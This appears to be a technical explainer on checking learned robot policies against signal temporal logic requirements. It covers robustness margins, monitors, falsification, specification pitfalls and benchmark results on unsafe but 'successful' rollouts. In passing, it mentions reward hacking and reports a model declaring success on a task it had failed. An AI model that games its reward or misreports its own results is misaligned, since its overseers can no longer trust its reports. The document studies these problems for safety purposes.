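# Runtime monitoring and falsification of learned robot policies against temporal-logic requirements

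## Learned policies, formal requirements and the two ways of checking them

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns a robot's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions, such as moving the arm slightly or closing a gripper. The network learns its behaviour from data, and engineers cannot tell from its weights how the robot will behave in a setting missing from that data, such as a new kitchen. Runtime monitoring and falsification check such a policy from its behaviour alone. Both start from a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold and when. A monitor is a program that reads the record of a run, often during the run, and reports whether the requirement holds. Falsification searches through simulated conditions for a run that violates the requirement.

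### How robots come by their policies

Most policies are trained by reinforcement learning, imitation learning, or a mixture of the two. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in simulation, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that it collects more of a numerical reward. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to reproduce what they did. Neither method guarantees that the policy will behave as intended. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking, where a policy earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted, and imitation that fits the demonstrations too closely and fails in situations they don't cover.

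Much current work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot actions. Developers build a VLA by taking a large model already trained on images and text and training it further on robot demonstrations. One VLA, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, is a standard point of comparison. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model with 552 billion parameters and attaches an action-generating network to it. With 10 demonstrations, the resulting VLA scored 87.8%, compared with 85.6% for a 2-billion-parameter model with 50 demonstrations. The larger VLA takes about a fifth of a second to produce each chunk of actions, a short sequence that the robot carries out before the policy produces the next one.

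General-purpose models have also begun to control robots without any robot-specific training. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ten simulated single-arm tasks, with the model issuing commands directly. It succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, against 18 of 50 for π0.5, which had no training on those tasks either. On a harder set of two-armed tasks, direct control succeeded in only 13 of 50 trials. Success rose to 24 of 50 when Astra reviewed action sequences proposed by π0.5, and 85.6% of the executed steps were then π0.5's own. The policy may therefore be two models working together, in which case a requirement has to apply to the pair. Astra was also slow. A 30-second walking run took 250 calls of about 40 seconds each, nearly three hours in all, and the simulated physics was paused during every call,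 which is not possible with a real robot.

These models are also unreliable at judging whether they have completed a task, so a policy's own report of success cannot replace an independent check. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study across 12 benchmarks and 8 physical robot configurations, found that Astra often struggles to verify whether it has physically succeeded. In one of the Galbot Team's trials, Astra had to stand an egg upright and declared success while the egg lay on its side.

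### What a success rate leaves out

LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, includes a task in which the robot must turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the episode. Researchers run many rollouts, use the benchmark to check whether each one reaches the goal, and report the fraction that do as the success rate. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) ran the policy π0.5 on the stove task 50 times, and it succeeded every time.

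In 47 of those 50 rollouts, though, the contact force on the robot exceeded 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, while a finger pressed the stove button. Mensah and Kress-Gazit took this limit from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. The benchmark's success check did not register the excess force because it uses only the objects' final positions. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeVLA-Bench* that a policy can also slam a bottle into a shelf, sweep a salt shaker off the counter or carry a cup at a tilt that would spill it, and still count as successful. Among the tabletop policies they tested, the fifteen with success rates above 90% broke some safety requirement in 18 to 28% of their rollouts.

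Checking how the robot did the task requires a record of the whole run. A trace is the values, recorded over time, of the signals that a requirement refers to. For the stove button, the contact force at each control step can be enough. LIBERO's controller takes twenty steps a second, so a 26-second rollout yields 520 numbers.

In simulation, those numbers come from privileged state, meaning the exact positions, forces and contacts that a simulator exposes but a real robot cannot measure directly. A physical robot relies instead on sensors and on perception software that can be wrong. Mensah and Kress-Gazit note that sensors deliver observations at different times and with different delays. A check that takes one line of code in the simulator may need a whole perception system on the robot.

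### Requirements that mention time

The verbal instruction does not specify the force. *Logic-VLA* (2026) makes the general point that natural language mainly describes what behaviour people want and does not necessarily specify how the robot should carry it out. Someone has to write the requirements for execution separately.

For the stove, Mensah and Kress-Gazit required the arm to press the button without sustained excessive force. The contact force must always stay below 280 N, and whenever it goes above 140 N, it must fall back below 140 N within half a second. They allowed brief rises because a simple 140 N limit treats a short knock and a long, hard shove alike, and most of the violations they looked at were brief rises, while others were sustained presses.

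"Always" and "within half a second" are the temporal parts of the stove requirement. Computer scientists have used such words formally since Amir Pnueli's 1977 work on linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines true-or-false observations with operators such as always, eventually and until. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate LTL with an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and eventually visit the break room. LTL can put events in order, but it cannot express time limits in seconds or forces in newtons. It also permits requirements like "forever" that no finite recording can confirm. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds thresholds on measured quantities and time windows, both of which the stove requirement needs. Checking a trace against an STL formula gives both a verdict and a robustness value, which is the margin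 by which the trace satisfies or violates the requirement.

Stating a requirement formally does not make it right. Fan and colleagues also appeal to ISO/TS 15066, but they limit contact force to 200 N, while Mensah and Kress-Gazit use 140 N. The specification concerns contact between robots and people, and neither group's simulated scenes include a person, so both numbers are stand-ins. Because the requirement is formal, anyone who disagrees with the number can change it and rerun the check on the same traces.

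### One run, many runs, all runs

A monitor checks a single run. Given the force trace from one press of the button, it returns a verdict on that press only. It needs neither a model of the robot nor access to the network's weights, so it works on an old recording, in a simulator, or on a real arm in mid-task, where an alarm can still change what happens.

A falsifier runs the policy in simulation as many times as its budget allows and applies a monitor to each trace. Between runs it might vary the arm's starting position, the stove's location, the button's stiffness and the lighting; the set of things it may vary is its search space. If a rollout violates the requirement, for example by holding the button at 150 N for a full second, that rollout and the conditions that produced it form a counterexample, which an engineer can replay. If no rollout violates the requirement, the result is much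 weaker. As Manganaris and colleagues put it, falsification gives no guarantee of correctness in the absence of a counterexample. The policy may still press too hard under conditions that lie between two that the search tried.

A proof covers every run of a model. For the stove, it would show that the force never stays above 140 N for longer than half a second, from any starting state in some set and under any disturbance the model includes. Falsification is logically close to proof. According to the survey, they differ by a single negation, since a proof shows that no bad starting state exists and falsification looks for one. In practice they differ widely, because a search can stop at the first violation and treat the policy and simulator as black boxes, whereas a proof has to account for how both work internally.

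*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, concludes that formal verdicts are strong only where the criterion, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its dynamics represent the task accurately. A monitor depends on the criterion and the state estimates, while falsifiers and proofs also depend on the dynamics. If the simulated button is stiffer than the real one, a falsifier may report a violation that never occurs on the real arm. If it is softer, a proof may hold for the model even though the real arm breaks the requirement.

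### Why proofs do not yet reach large policies

A proof would give the strongest guarantee, and researchers have proofs for small systems. Manganaris and colleagues review the main approaches, each of which has difficulty with systems much simpler than a vision-language-action (VLA) model controlling a robot in a kitchen.

Model checking, the classical method for software, replaces the system with a finite set of states and explores every possible execution. One early success with a neural controller involved a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor with a laser scanner, and it assumed linear dynamics and a particular simple type of network. The number of states explodes as the system grows, and the survey calls the assumption that such a model can be faithful "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases".

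Reachability analysis keeps the motion continuous and computes a set that encloses every state the robot could reach. The set has to be an overestimate, and the error compounds from step to step, so the set can come to include collisions that the robot would never have. The methods that propagate such sets forward in time also need highly accurate, deterministic models in specific formats, and they have mostly been demonstrated on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Other reachability methods solve for the safe states on a grid, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions in joint positions and velocities alone. Ten grid values for each would make 100 trillion cells, without including the pot, the button or the camera. Neural approximations of the solution reduce the computation, but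 the safety result then also depends on the approximation being accurate.

A certificate function avoids the enumeration by assigning a number to each state, chosen so that if the number can never cross zero, the robot never leaves the safe region. Certificates scale better and can work without an explicit model, but they cover little beyond staying in a safe set or settling towards a target. When the certificate is a neural network, training does not guarantee that it has the necessary property everywhere, so that property needs a separate proof.

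Many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, in which data passes through a stack of simple layers. Current policies rely on transformers and diffusion models, which build an action by removing noise in repeated steps. Researchers have begun to analyse these architectures, but the survey still lists the size and complexity of policy models as a bottleneck.

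For an arm at a stove, modelling the world is probably the harder half of the problem. The policy acts on camera images, so a proof about it needs a mathematical description of every image the scene could produce, with any pot, reflection or lamp. Faster computers would not provide that description. Proofs are still useful for smaller pieces, such as showing that the space an arm could sweep through during one planned motion does not touch an obstacle. Monitoring and falsification already trade some strength of guarantee for scale, and Manganaris and colleagues expect progress on whole policies to come from the same trade.

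### Where the methods came from

Both methods are older than the policies discussed here. In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL and a procedure that automatically turned a formula into a monitor, which they tested on simulation traces. The monitor gave only a yes-or-no verdict. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) showed that such a verdict can hide how close a signal is to failing. Their example required a signal that drops below −10 to rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals both met this requirement, but a little noise would make one of them fail. They defined robustness as the size of the disturbance a signal can tolerate before its verdict changes. In 2010 Alexandre Donzé and Maler added a measure of how far a signal can shift in time before its verdict changes.

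Margins can guide a search for failures, because a run that passes narrowly is nearer to failure than one that passes easily. Donzé's Breach, a Matlab toolbox, computed such margins from 2010. In *S-TaLiRo* (2011), Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented a tool that used randomised optimisation to look for the trace with the lowest margin. They reported that Breach could not at that time falsify arbitrary models in Simulink, simulation software used widely in the car and aircraft industries. Verimag, the Grenoble laboratory that hosts Breach's page, now lists falsification among Breach's uses.

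*S-TaLiRo* demonstrated its search on a heating system for ten rooms, varying the starting temperatures and one input signal until it found a run that violated the lower limits on room temperature. The tool accepted user-written functions as well as Simulink models, and required only that the system return a trace. A neural network can meet that requirement as easily as a thermostat can, which is the main reason these methods could move from control engineering to learned policies.

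For a policy like π0.5, the work runs roughly as follows. An engineer writes the requirement and computes its margin on recorded rollouts, which already exposes faults that the success rate did not show. A falsifier then searches for worse faults in simulation. If it finds none, someone has to decide how strongly that suggests the policy meets the requirement. Engineers test any counterexample on the real robot to confirm it and then use it to repair the policy. Once the robot is in use, a monitor checks each run as it happens and, if possible, warns before a violation. It has to work from camera images, without the privileged state available in simulation. Engineers also need to decide in advance how the robot should respond to an alarm, because an arm that simply freezes with its finger on the stove button keeps pressing it, which the requirement forbids.

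## Writing a requirement and computing its margin

To check the stove rule automatically, an engineer has to turn "no sustained excessive force" into a formula with only one interpretation. The smallest conditions in an STL formula are predicates, such as "contact force is below 140 N". A monitor stores this predicate as 140 minus the force and checks whether the result is positive or negative. The rest of the language combines predicates or specifies when they must hold.

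The standard grammar has five cases. In the form used by Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, with φ standing for any formula, it reads:

φ ::= true | f(x) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ₁ and φ₂ | φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂

Here f(x) is a calculation on the recorded signals, and [a,b] is the time window from a to b seconds from now. Each φ on the right can be any of the five cases, so formulas can nest. The other operators are abbreviations. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", "eventually A" means "true until A", and "always A" means that "not A" never happens in the window.

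Each construction has a rule for its truth and a matching rule for its robustness, or margin.

| Formula | True at time t when | Margin at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) is zero or more at t | the value of f(x) at t |
| not A | A is false | minus the margin of A |
| A and B | both are true | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | at least one is true | the larger of the two margins |
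| if A then B | A is false or B is true | the larger of B's margin and minus A's margin |
| always[a,b] A | A is true throughout the window | the smallest margin of A in the window |
| eventually[a,b] A | A is true at some moment in the window | the largest margin of A in the window |
| A until[a,b] B | B is true at some moment t′ in the window, and A is true from t to t′ | for each t′, the smaller of B's margin at t′ and A's lowest margin from t to t′; then the largest of these |

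An "and" fails if either part fails, so its margin is the smaller of the two parts' margins. An "or" needs only one part to hold, so its margin is the larger of the two. "Always" applies "and" across time, so it takes the smallest margin over that time, and "eventually" applies "or" across time, so it takes the largest.

As an example of "until", suppose a robot must grip a cup with more than 5 N until the cup is less than 1 cm above the table. At four successive steps the grip is 8, 7, 6 and 2 N and the height is 10, 4, 0.5 and 0 cm. The grip margins are then 3, 2, 1 and −3, and the height margins are −9, −3, 0.5 and 1. For each step, the monitor takes the smaller of the height margin at that step and the lowest grip margin up to and including that step. This gives −9 and −3 for the first two steps, where the cup is still too high, 0.5 for the third, and −3 for the fourth, where the grip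 is too weak. The largest of these is 0.5, so the requirement holds. That 0.5 is in centimetres, but with other readings the result could have been in newtons, and mixing scales like this can mislead a search for violations.

Tools differ on whether "until" requires the grip to hold at the moment the cup arrives. If the gripper opens at step three, just as the cup arrives, the rule in the table gives −3 because the grip must still hold at that step. The basic "until" of Fainekos and Pappas requires the grip to hold only strictly between the start and the arrival, so it gives +0.5.

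A monitor computes the margin from the predicates upward, producing a series of margins for each part of the formula. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) gives an algorithm that does this in time proportional to the length of the trace. For "eventually", the algorithm keeps a short list of values that could still become the window's maximum, and drops any value once a later one equals or exceeds it. A wide window therefore takes no more time to process than a narrow one.

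### The stove rule, step by step

Suppose the contact force, sampled every 0.1 seconds, is 90, 150, 210, 190, 160, 145, 150 and 130 N. The timed rule from Mensah and Kress-Gazit then requires that, at every moment, the force is below 280 N and was below 140 N at some point in the last 0.5 seconds.

| Time (s) | Force (N) | 280 − force | 140 − force | Largest "140 − force" in the last 0.5 s | Smaller of the two parts |
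|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 90 | 190 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 130 | −10 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 210 | 70 | −70 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 190 | 90 | −50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 160 | 120 | −20 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 145 | 135 | −5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 130 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.7 | 130 | 150 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Up to 0.5 seconds, the window still includes the opening reading of 90 N, so the 140 N part of the rule passes by 50 N. At 0.6 seconds that reading drops out, leaving 150, 210, 190, 160, 145 and 150 N. The lowest of these, 145 N, is over the limit by 5 N. The margin for "always" is the smallest number in the last column, −5 N, so the trace violates the rule. For the plain rule "always below 140 N", the margin is the smallest number in the fourth column, which is −70 N, at 0.2 seconds.

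The timed rule tolerates five readings in a row at or above 140 N and fails on the sixth. The height of the peak doesn't affect the margin as long as the force stays under 280 N. If the 210 N reading had been 270 N, the margin would still be −5. The 145 N reading determines the margin because it is the closest the force came to dropping back below 140 N. If that reading had been 139 N, the trace would have passed with a margin of 1.

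This rule has a loophole because a single dip below 140 N restarts the time limit. A finger can repeat four readings at 270 N and one at 139 N indefinitely and still pass with a margin of 1 N. Preventing this kind of pressing requires a different rule, such as one that requires the force to stay below 140 N for some minimum time after each press.

### Looking back and looking forward

The stove rule uses past-time operators, whose windows run backwards from the present. Mensah and Kress-Gazit call them "historically" (always, so far), "once" (at some earlier moment) and "since". "A since B" holds if B was true at some step in the window and A has been true at every step after it, as in "the force has stayed below 140 N since the gripper opened".

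The same rule has a future-time form: always, if the force is at or above 140 N, then eventually, within the next 0.5 seconds, it is below 140 N. On the example trace this also gives −5, from the same six readings, but the −5 is now the value at 0.1 seconds, when the press began. A live monitor cannot compute that value until 0.6 seconds. With a past-time formula, the value for the present moment depends only on readings that have already arrived. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) restricts its monitors to past-time formulas for this reason.

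A formula's horizon is the length of trace needed to evaluate it. It equals the largest sum of upper time bounds along any chain of nested operators, a rule given in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016). "Once in the last 0.5 seconds" has a horizon of 0.5 seconds, which covers five earlier readings in the example and ten at LIBERO's twenty steps a second. Nesting this formula inside "historically, over the last second" extends the horizon to 1.5 seconds.

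Near the start or end of a recording, part of the window is missing. The table above used the available readings, which did no harm because the first reading was low. If the recording had begun in mid-press at 150 N, the first row would show −10, a violation before half a second had passed. Hoxha and colleagues avoid this by reporting values only once the history is as long as the horizon. Future-time formulas have the same problem at the end of an episode. If the window is empty, the convention in Fainekos and Pappas gives "always" a margin of plus infinity and "eventually" a margin of minus infinity. A recording that stops early can therefore make an "always" rule easier to pass and an "eventually" rule harder.

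### What the sign and the size establish

Donzé and colleagues state two properties that justify using the margin. The first, soundness, is that a positive margin means the trace satisfies the formula and a negative margin means the trace violates it. The second is that the verdict stays the same if every predicate value changes by less than the size of the margin at every moment.

The safe distance follows from the rules in the table. If no number in a list changes by more than 3, its minimum and maximum cannot either, and "not" only flips a sign. So however deeply a formula is nested, its margin cannot change by more than the largest change in a predicate value. For the stove trace, a force sensor whose error is always under 5 N cannot have produced a false violation. If the sensor can be off by 6 N, the true force at 0.5 seconds might have been 139 N, which would make the press acceptable.

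Fainekos and Pappas prove that the computed margin is only a lower bound on the true distance to a changed verdict. An extreme case is the requirement "the force is below 140 N, or it is at least 140 N", which no trace can violate, yet its computed margin at 141 N is only 1.

The margin's size also depends on how the engineer wrote the predicate. Comparing the square of the force with the square of 140 gives the same verdicts, but a reading of 150 N then scores −2,900 instead of −10. For this reason, *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) treats the choice of signal as part of the formula. It also distinguishes the margin from robustness in the more common sense, which is how far a system's parameters can vary before its behaviour changes. The distinction matters a lot for a learned policy, because a margin of 50 N on one rollout does not measure how far someone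 could move the stove, or dim the lamp, before the policy presses 50 N harder.

A margin of exactly zero does not determine whether a requirement is satisfied. At 140 N, "at most 140 N" is true and "below 140 N" is false, yet both have a margin of zero. The soundness result of Donzé and colleagues therefore excludes zero, and *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) contains a similar caution about predicates. Mensah and Kress-Gazit state that the sign and the truth value match in both directions, but this fails at zero because their predicates count zero as true. Hoxha and colleagues can count zero as satisfied without contradiction because their formulas contain no "not". Fan and colleagues write their force clause as "less than 200 N" but accept a margin of zero as safe, so a contact of exactly 200 N would pass.

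A margin of exactly zero occurs rarely with a measured force but very often with counts. For example, the requirement "the number of contacts between the arm and itself is at most zero" has a margin of exactly zero on every run that satisfies it. Fan and colleagues record such signals as 0 or 1 and set the threshold at 0.5, so the margin is never zero.

### Rules that pass because nothing happened

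If-then rules are easy to get wrong because they hold whenever the condition is false. Fan and colleagues require that if the robot is carrying an object, the object tilts by less than 15°. They define "carrying" as gripped and more than 5 cm up, so a robot that never lifts the object satisfies the rule at every step.

This problem shows up as a good score on rollouts in which little happened. The remedy is to count how often the condition became true and to report rollouts where it never did separately from those that passed. Fan and colleagues ran a related check on 81 combinations of policy and task suite. In 70 of them, every rollout involved some contact, and in each of the others, at most 7.2% of rollouts had none, so idle robots were not inflating the safety scores. When a clause has nothing to refer to, such as spilling from an empty bowl, they record no value instead of a pass.

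If-then rules can also hide how bad a violation is. Suppose "carrying" is a 0-or-1 signal with its threshold at 0.5, and the tilt limit is 15°. While the robot carries the cup, the condition contributes −0.5, and the rule's margin is the larger of that and the tilt margin. Tilts of 16° and 60° therefore both score −0.5. Giving the condition a margin of plus or minus infinity, so that it only switches the rule on and off, restores the true values of −1 and −45.

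### What happens between two samples

The requirement concerns the real force, but the monitor has only one reading every tenth of a second. Donzé and colleagues join the readings with straight lines. On the stove trace, this puts the force above 140 N from about 0.08 to 0.65 seconds, and the worst margin stays at −5. *Temporal Logic Robustness for General Signal Classes* reports that how the gaps between readings are filled significantly affects the computed margin.

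Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which samples are enough. One is that, between samples, the signal moves no further than the margin. The fastest change in the stove trace is 60 N in a tenth of a second. If the force can never change faster than that, it stays within 30 N of the nearest reading, so the 280 N part, which passes by at least 70 N, also holds between samples. The −5 is less certain, because at the same rate of change the force could have dipped to about 118 N between the readings at 0.5 and 0.6 seconds, which would have satisfied the rule.

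Hard contacts may well be faster. In LIBERO rollouts that exceeded Fan and colleagues' 200 N limit, the longest stretch above it was typically one control step, a twentieth of a second. Slower recording could miss many of these spikes. Even at full rate, the simulator computes contact only once per step and smooths brief impacts. A quick test is to delete every other reading and score the trace again. If the verdict changes, the sampling is too coarse for that rule.

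### The right number on the wrong quantity

Unit mistakes tend to produce rules that no trace violates. The angle between two directions is at most 3.14 radians, so if a tilt limit of 15 degrees is applied to a signal in radians, every trace satisfies it with a margin of at least 11.8. Fan and colleagues store their limit on how far the robot may push a bystander object as 0.005 metres. Entering 5, with millimetres in mind, would allow the object to move five metres.

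Time windows also have units. Mensah and Kress-Gazit define windows in control steps, though their tool also accepts seconds. If a monitor treats a 0.5-second window as half a step, the window contains only the current reading, and the stove trace scores −70 instead of −5. If the window is correct but the control period is set to 0.05 seconds when the data came every 0.1, the monitor looks back ten readings. The window then always includes the opening 90 N, and the trace passes by 50.

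Reference frames cause subtler errors. Fan and colleagues measure tilt from the object's starting orientation, not from vertical. A cup that starts with a 10° lean and gains another 14° in the same direction ends up 24° from upright and passes. A robot that picks up a bottle lying on its side and turns it upright in the air fails. Both results are correct under this definition, but anyone who reads the clause as a rule about spilling will misinterpret them. The benchmark's data files can also mislead, because they store this object tilt under a name that refers to the robot's wrist.

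To reduce such errors, Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool lists each signal with its unit and reference frame where the simulator supplies them, and checks before a run that every name in a formula exists in the scene. This check catches misspellings and missing objects, but not a threshold taken from a different quantity. Fan and colleagues tried adding a limit of 87 newton-metres on the torque from external contacts. They took the figure from the arm's data sheet, where it applies to the torque at individual joints, a different quantity in the same unit. The new clause ran without trouble and flagged 4.0 to 6.5% of rollouts for three policies, which seemed plausible. They left it out of their scores because they could not justify the limit.

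### Clauses that the task has to break

A requirement can conflict with the task. Sliding a wine bottle into a rack takes a tilt of about 60°, so a clause that limits tilt to 15° rejects every successful run. Turning a knob violates a rule against moving anything but the target if the monitor does not count the knob as the target. *Logic-VLA*, whose policy takes an STL formula as an input, assumes that the formula and the verbal instruction do not conflict, so someone has to check this for each task.

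Fan and colleagues do so by giving each task tags, such as "requires extreme tilt". Each clause lists which tags it needs and which switch it off. The weakness is that a clause is on or off for the whole episode. In the stove-and-moka-pot task, the bystander clause is off because the robot has to turn the knob, so the benchmark also ignores anything the robot knocks aside while it carries the pot. Applying the clause only during the carrying phase would fix this, but it would add another if-then condition to get right.

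Such a conflict shows up as a clause that nearly every successful rollout breaks, whichever policy is running. In one simulated kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful rollout, from every policy, broke at least one clause. Fan and colleagues do not conclude that the task makes this unavoidable, since all the policies might share a flaw. A slow, careful human demonstration that also breaks the clause would be better evidence that the clause is at fault.

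### From a sentence to a formula

An English sentence can often be read in several ways, so writing it as a formula means choosing one. In English, "Hold the cup until it reaches the tray" allows for the cup never reaching the tray, but the STL "until" requires it to arrive within the window. "The force must drop within half a second" can mean within half a second of the start of the episode or of any moment when the force is high. Only the second meaning needs an "always" around the "eventually".

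The end of a window is also easy to get wrong. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. With full throttle early on and none later, the car peaks at just under 120 inside the window and passes with a margin of 0.42, but it exceeds 120 shortly afterwards. Full throttle throughout gives a speed of 120.2 at 20 seconds and a margin of −0.21. If the engineer meant a general speed limit, the formula should have failed the first run too. One clue is that the worst margin falls at the very edge of the window. This is easy to spot with Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' monitor, which returns both the margin and the moment that determines it.

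### Testing a formula on known traces

A practical way to catch all these errors is to run the formula on short traces whose correct verdicts are already known. Three such traces are enough to expose several mistakes in the stove rule. Each has eight readings, 0.1 seconds apart, and starts at 90 N. The short knock rises to 200 N for two readings and then returns to 90 N. The long press rises to 150 N for the remaining seven readings. The spike rises to 300 N for one reading and then returns to 90 N.

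| Version of the rule | Short knock (should pass) | Long press (should fail) | Spike (should fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | +50 | −10 | −20 |
| Window holds only the current reading | −60 | −10 | −160 |
| Window twice as long | +50 | +50 | −20 |
| "Always" left out | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| "And" written in place of "if … then" | −50 | −50 | −50 |

The version that checks only the current reading correctly rejects both bad traces, so the harmless knock is needed to show that it is too strict. The knock cannot reveal the error in the version whose window is twice as long. A fuller set would add traces just on either side of each limit, such as one with five readings above 140 N and another with six, and a trace in which the robot never touches the stove.

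The next test is to score recorded rollouts, which takes little compute. Fan and colleagues scored 600 stored rollouts with the trial torque clause and all the existing ones in 1.3 seconds on a single processor core. They looked for any clause that never fires, always fires or duplicates another. It also helps to check when violations happen. Of their 22,500 rollouts, 17 broke a clause in the first frame, before the policy had done anything. Twelve of those came from a single starting scene that already contained a contact force above 200 N.

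## What formal scoring found in current manipulation policies

In 2026 several groups scored thousands of simulated VLA rollouts against temporal-logic formulas. All of them found policies that reach the goal but break a safety requirement on the way. Their estimates range from 6% to more than half of successful rollouts, depending on the tasks, rules and limits.

### How often successful rollouts break a rule

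Fan and colleagues scored 22,500 rollouts from 24 policies. Eighteen policies ran on LIBERO's tabletop tasks and nine on RoboCasa-365, a benchmark of simulated household kitchens. Three ran on both, so the results have 27 entries. The scoring uses eight families of clauses, and each task's tags determine which are active, typically four or five. The percentages below count only rollouts where the clause applied.

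| Clause | Limit | Broken on LIBERO | Broken on RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of any contact | 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | no signal | 35.6% |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | no signal | 1.0% |
| Movement of a bystander object | 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
| Downward slip in the gripper | 2 cm | 0% | no signal |
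| Joint torque | 87 N·m | 0% | 0% |
| Arm touching itself | never | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Four clauses accounted for every violation on LIBERO, and which one was violated most often varied with the tasks. In the suite that varies object positions, π0.5 pushed an object not involved in the task too far in 23.5% of rollouts and exceeded the force limit in 1%. In the suite that varies the goal, which includes turning on the stove, it pushed such an object too far in 9.5% of rollouts and exceeded the force limit in 23.5%.

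Fifteen LIBERO policies had success rates above 90%, and their unsafe rates ranged from 18% to 28%. The safest was VLA-Adapter, which succeeded in 97.6% of its rollouts. Results were worse in the kitchens, where the share of successful rollouts that broke at least one rule ranged from 38% to 56% across policies. Fan and colleagues pooled 18,000 rollouts to compare failures with successes. They found that 58% of failures broke a rule, against 22% of successes, though a success rate already counts the failures.

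LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 share a physics engine, so a quirk of its contact model could affect results on both. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different engine in *ManiGuard* and built 200 household tasks around safety rules. Over more than 23,000 rollouts, 6 to 21% of successes broke a rule, depending on the policy.

The results also show that a policy can score as safe by doing very little. Before any training on these tasks, π0.5 engaged with a task object in only 41% of rollouts. It broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all rollouts, so 78% counted as safe. After training on demonstrations that had passed the safety check, it engaged with an object in 84% of rollouts and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 18% of the total. The share of safe rollouts rose only from 78% to 82%, although the policy was less than half as likely to break a rule when it engaged with an object.

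### How bad the violations are

A yes-or-no verdict treats a contact of 201 N like one of 500 N. Margins distinguish them, but a margin in newtons cannot be averaged with one in degrees. Fan and colleagues convert both to a common scale with their Violation Severity Index. For each clause they choose a second value, s, that marks a clearly severe violation. With τ as the limit and ρ as the rollout's margin, the depth of a violation is

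d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − τ|)

For the force clauses, τ is 200 N and s is 400 N. A peak of 201 N has a margin of −1 and a depth of 0.005, a peak of 300 N has a depth of 0.5, and any peak of 400 N or more has a depth of 1. A rollout's score is the depth of its worst violation, and a policy's index is the average score over all its rollouts, with safe ones counting as zero. If eight rollouts in ten are safe, one peaks at 300 N and one at 500 N, the index is 0.15. The index averaged 0.139 for the LIBERO policies and 0.251 for the kitchen policies.

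A policy can lower its count of unsafe successes by failing more often, and the severity index corrects for this. On RoboCasa-365, the older policy π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, 12.3% of its rollouts, partly because it succeeded in only 32.4%. But its severity index was the worst of the nine policies, at 0.318, compared with 0.195 for π0.5.

The severity index is most informative when two policies break the same clause, and less reliable for comparing violations of different clauses. Nudging a salt shaker by 10 mm, tilting a cup by 30°, hitting a cupboard with 400 N and any contact of the arm with itself all score 1, but Fan and colleagues say that the severe values do not represent equal harm.

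### When the success label is wrong

Margins are also useful for the task goal. Mensah and Kress-Gazit rewrote the benchmarks' own success checks as formulas and computed the margins while the policies ran, which lengthened the control loop by about 18%. In one LIBERO task, the robot must put two mugs on two plates. The benchmark requires each mug to touch its plate, with its centre less than 30 mm horizontally from the plate's centre. VLA-Adapter succeeded in 50 of 50 rollouts and π0.5 in 45.

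All five π0.5 failures were within 4 mm of the threshold, with both mugs resting on their plates. Anyone judging by the verbal instruction would call them successes, and the two policies would both score 100%. The apparent ten-point gap came entirely from the benchmark's choice of threshold. In a task with a packet of pudding and a basket, one rollout passed by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, though both packets ended up near the basket's edge.

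The same mug task also produced successes that did not last. The benchmark stops a rollout the first time its check passes. Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran 47 successful rollouts of another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, and let the policy act for one more second after the check passed. The goal held throughout that second in only 16 of them. In one, the gripper was still holding the mug when the check passed, and the robot then lifted it again by 26.5 mm.

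The other 31 are not necessarily failures. A policy may briefly disturb a mug while letting go of it, then leave it in the right place. A fairer requirement would be that the goal holds for a full second before some deadline. Checking that would take a longer rerun, because the extra second is too short for a mug to settle and then stay put for that long.

Scoring each part of the goal separately also shows why a rollout failed. In a bowl-stacking task from another benchmark, RoboDojo, all six of π0.5's failures received the same partial score, but at least two of them would need different fixes. In one, the bowls were correctly stacked but the arms had not returned to their starting positions. In the other, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

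### Whether more capable policies are safer

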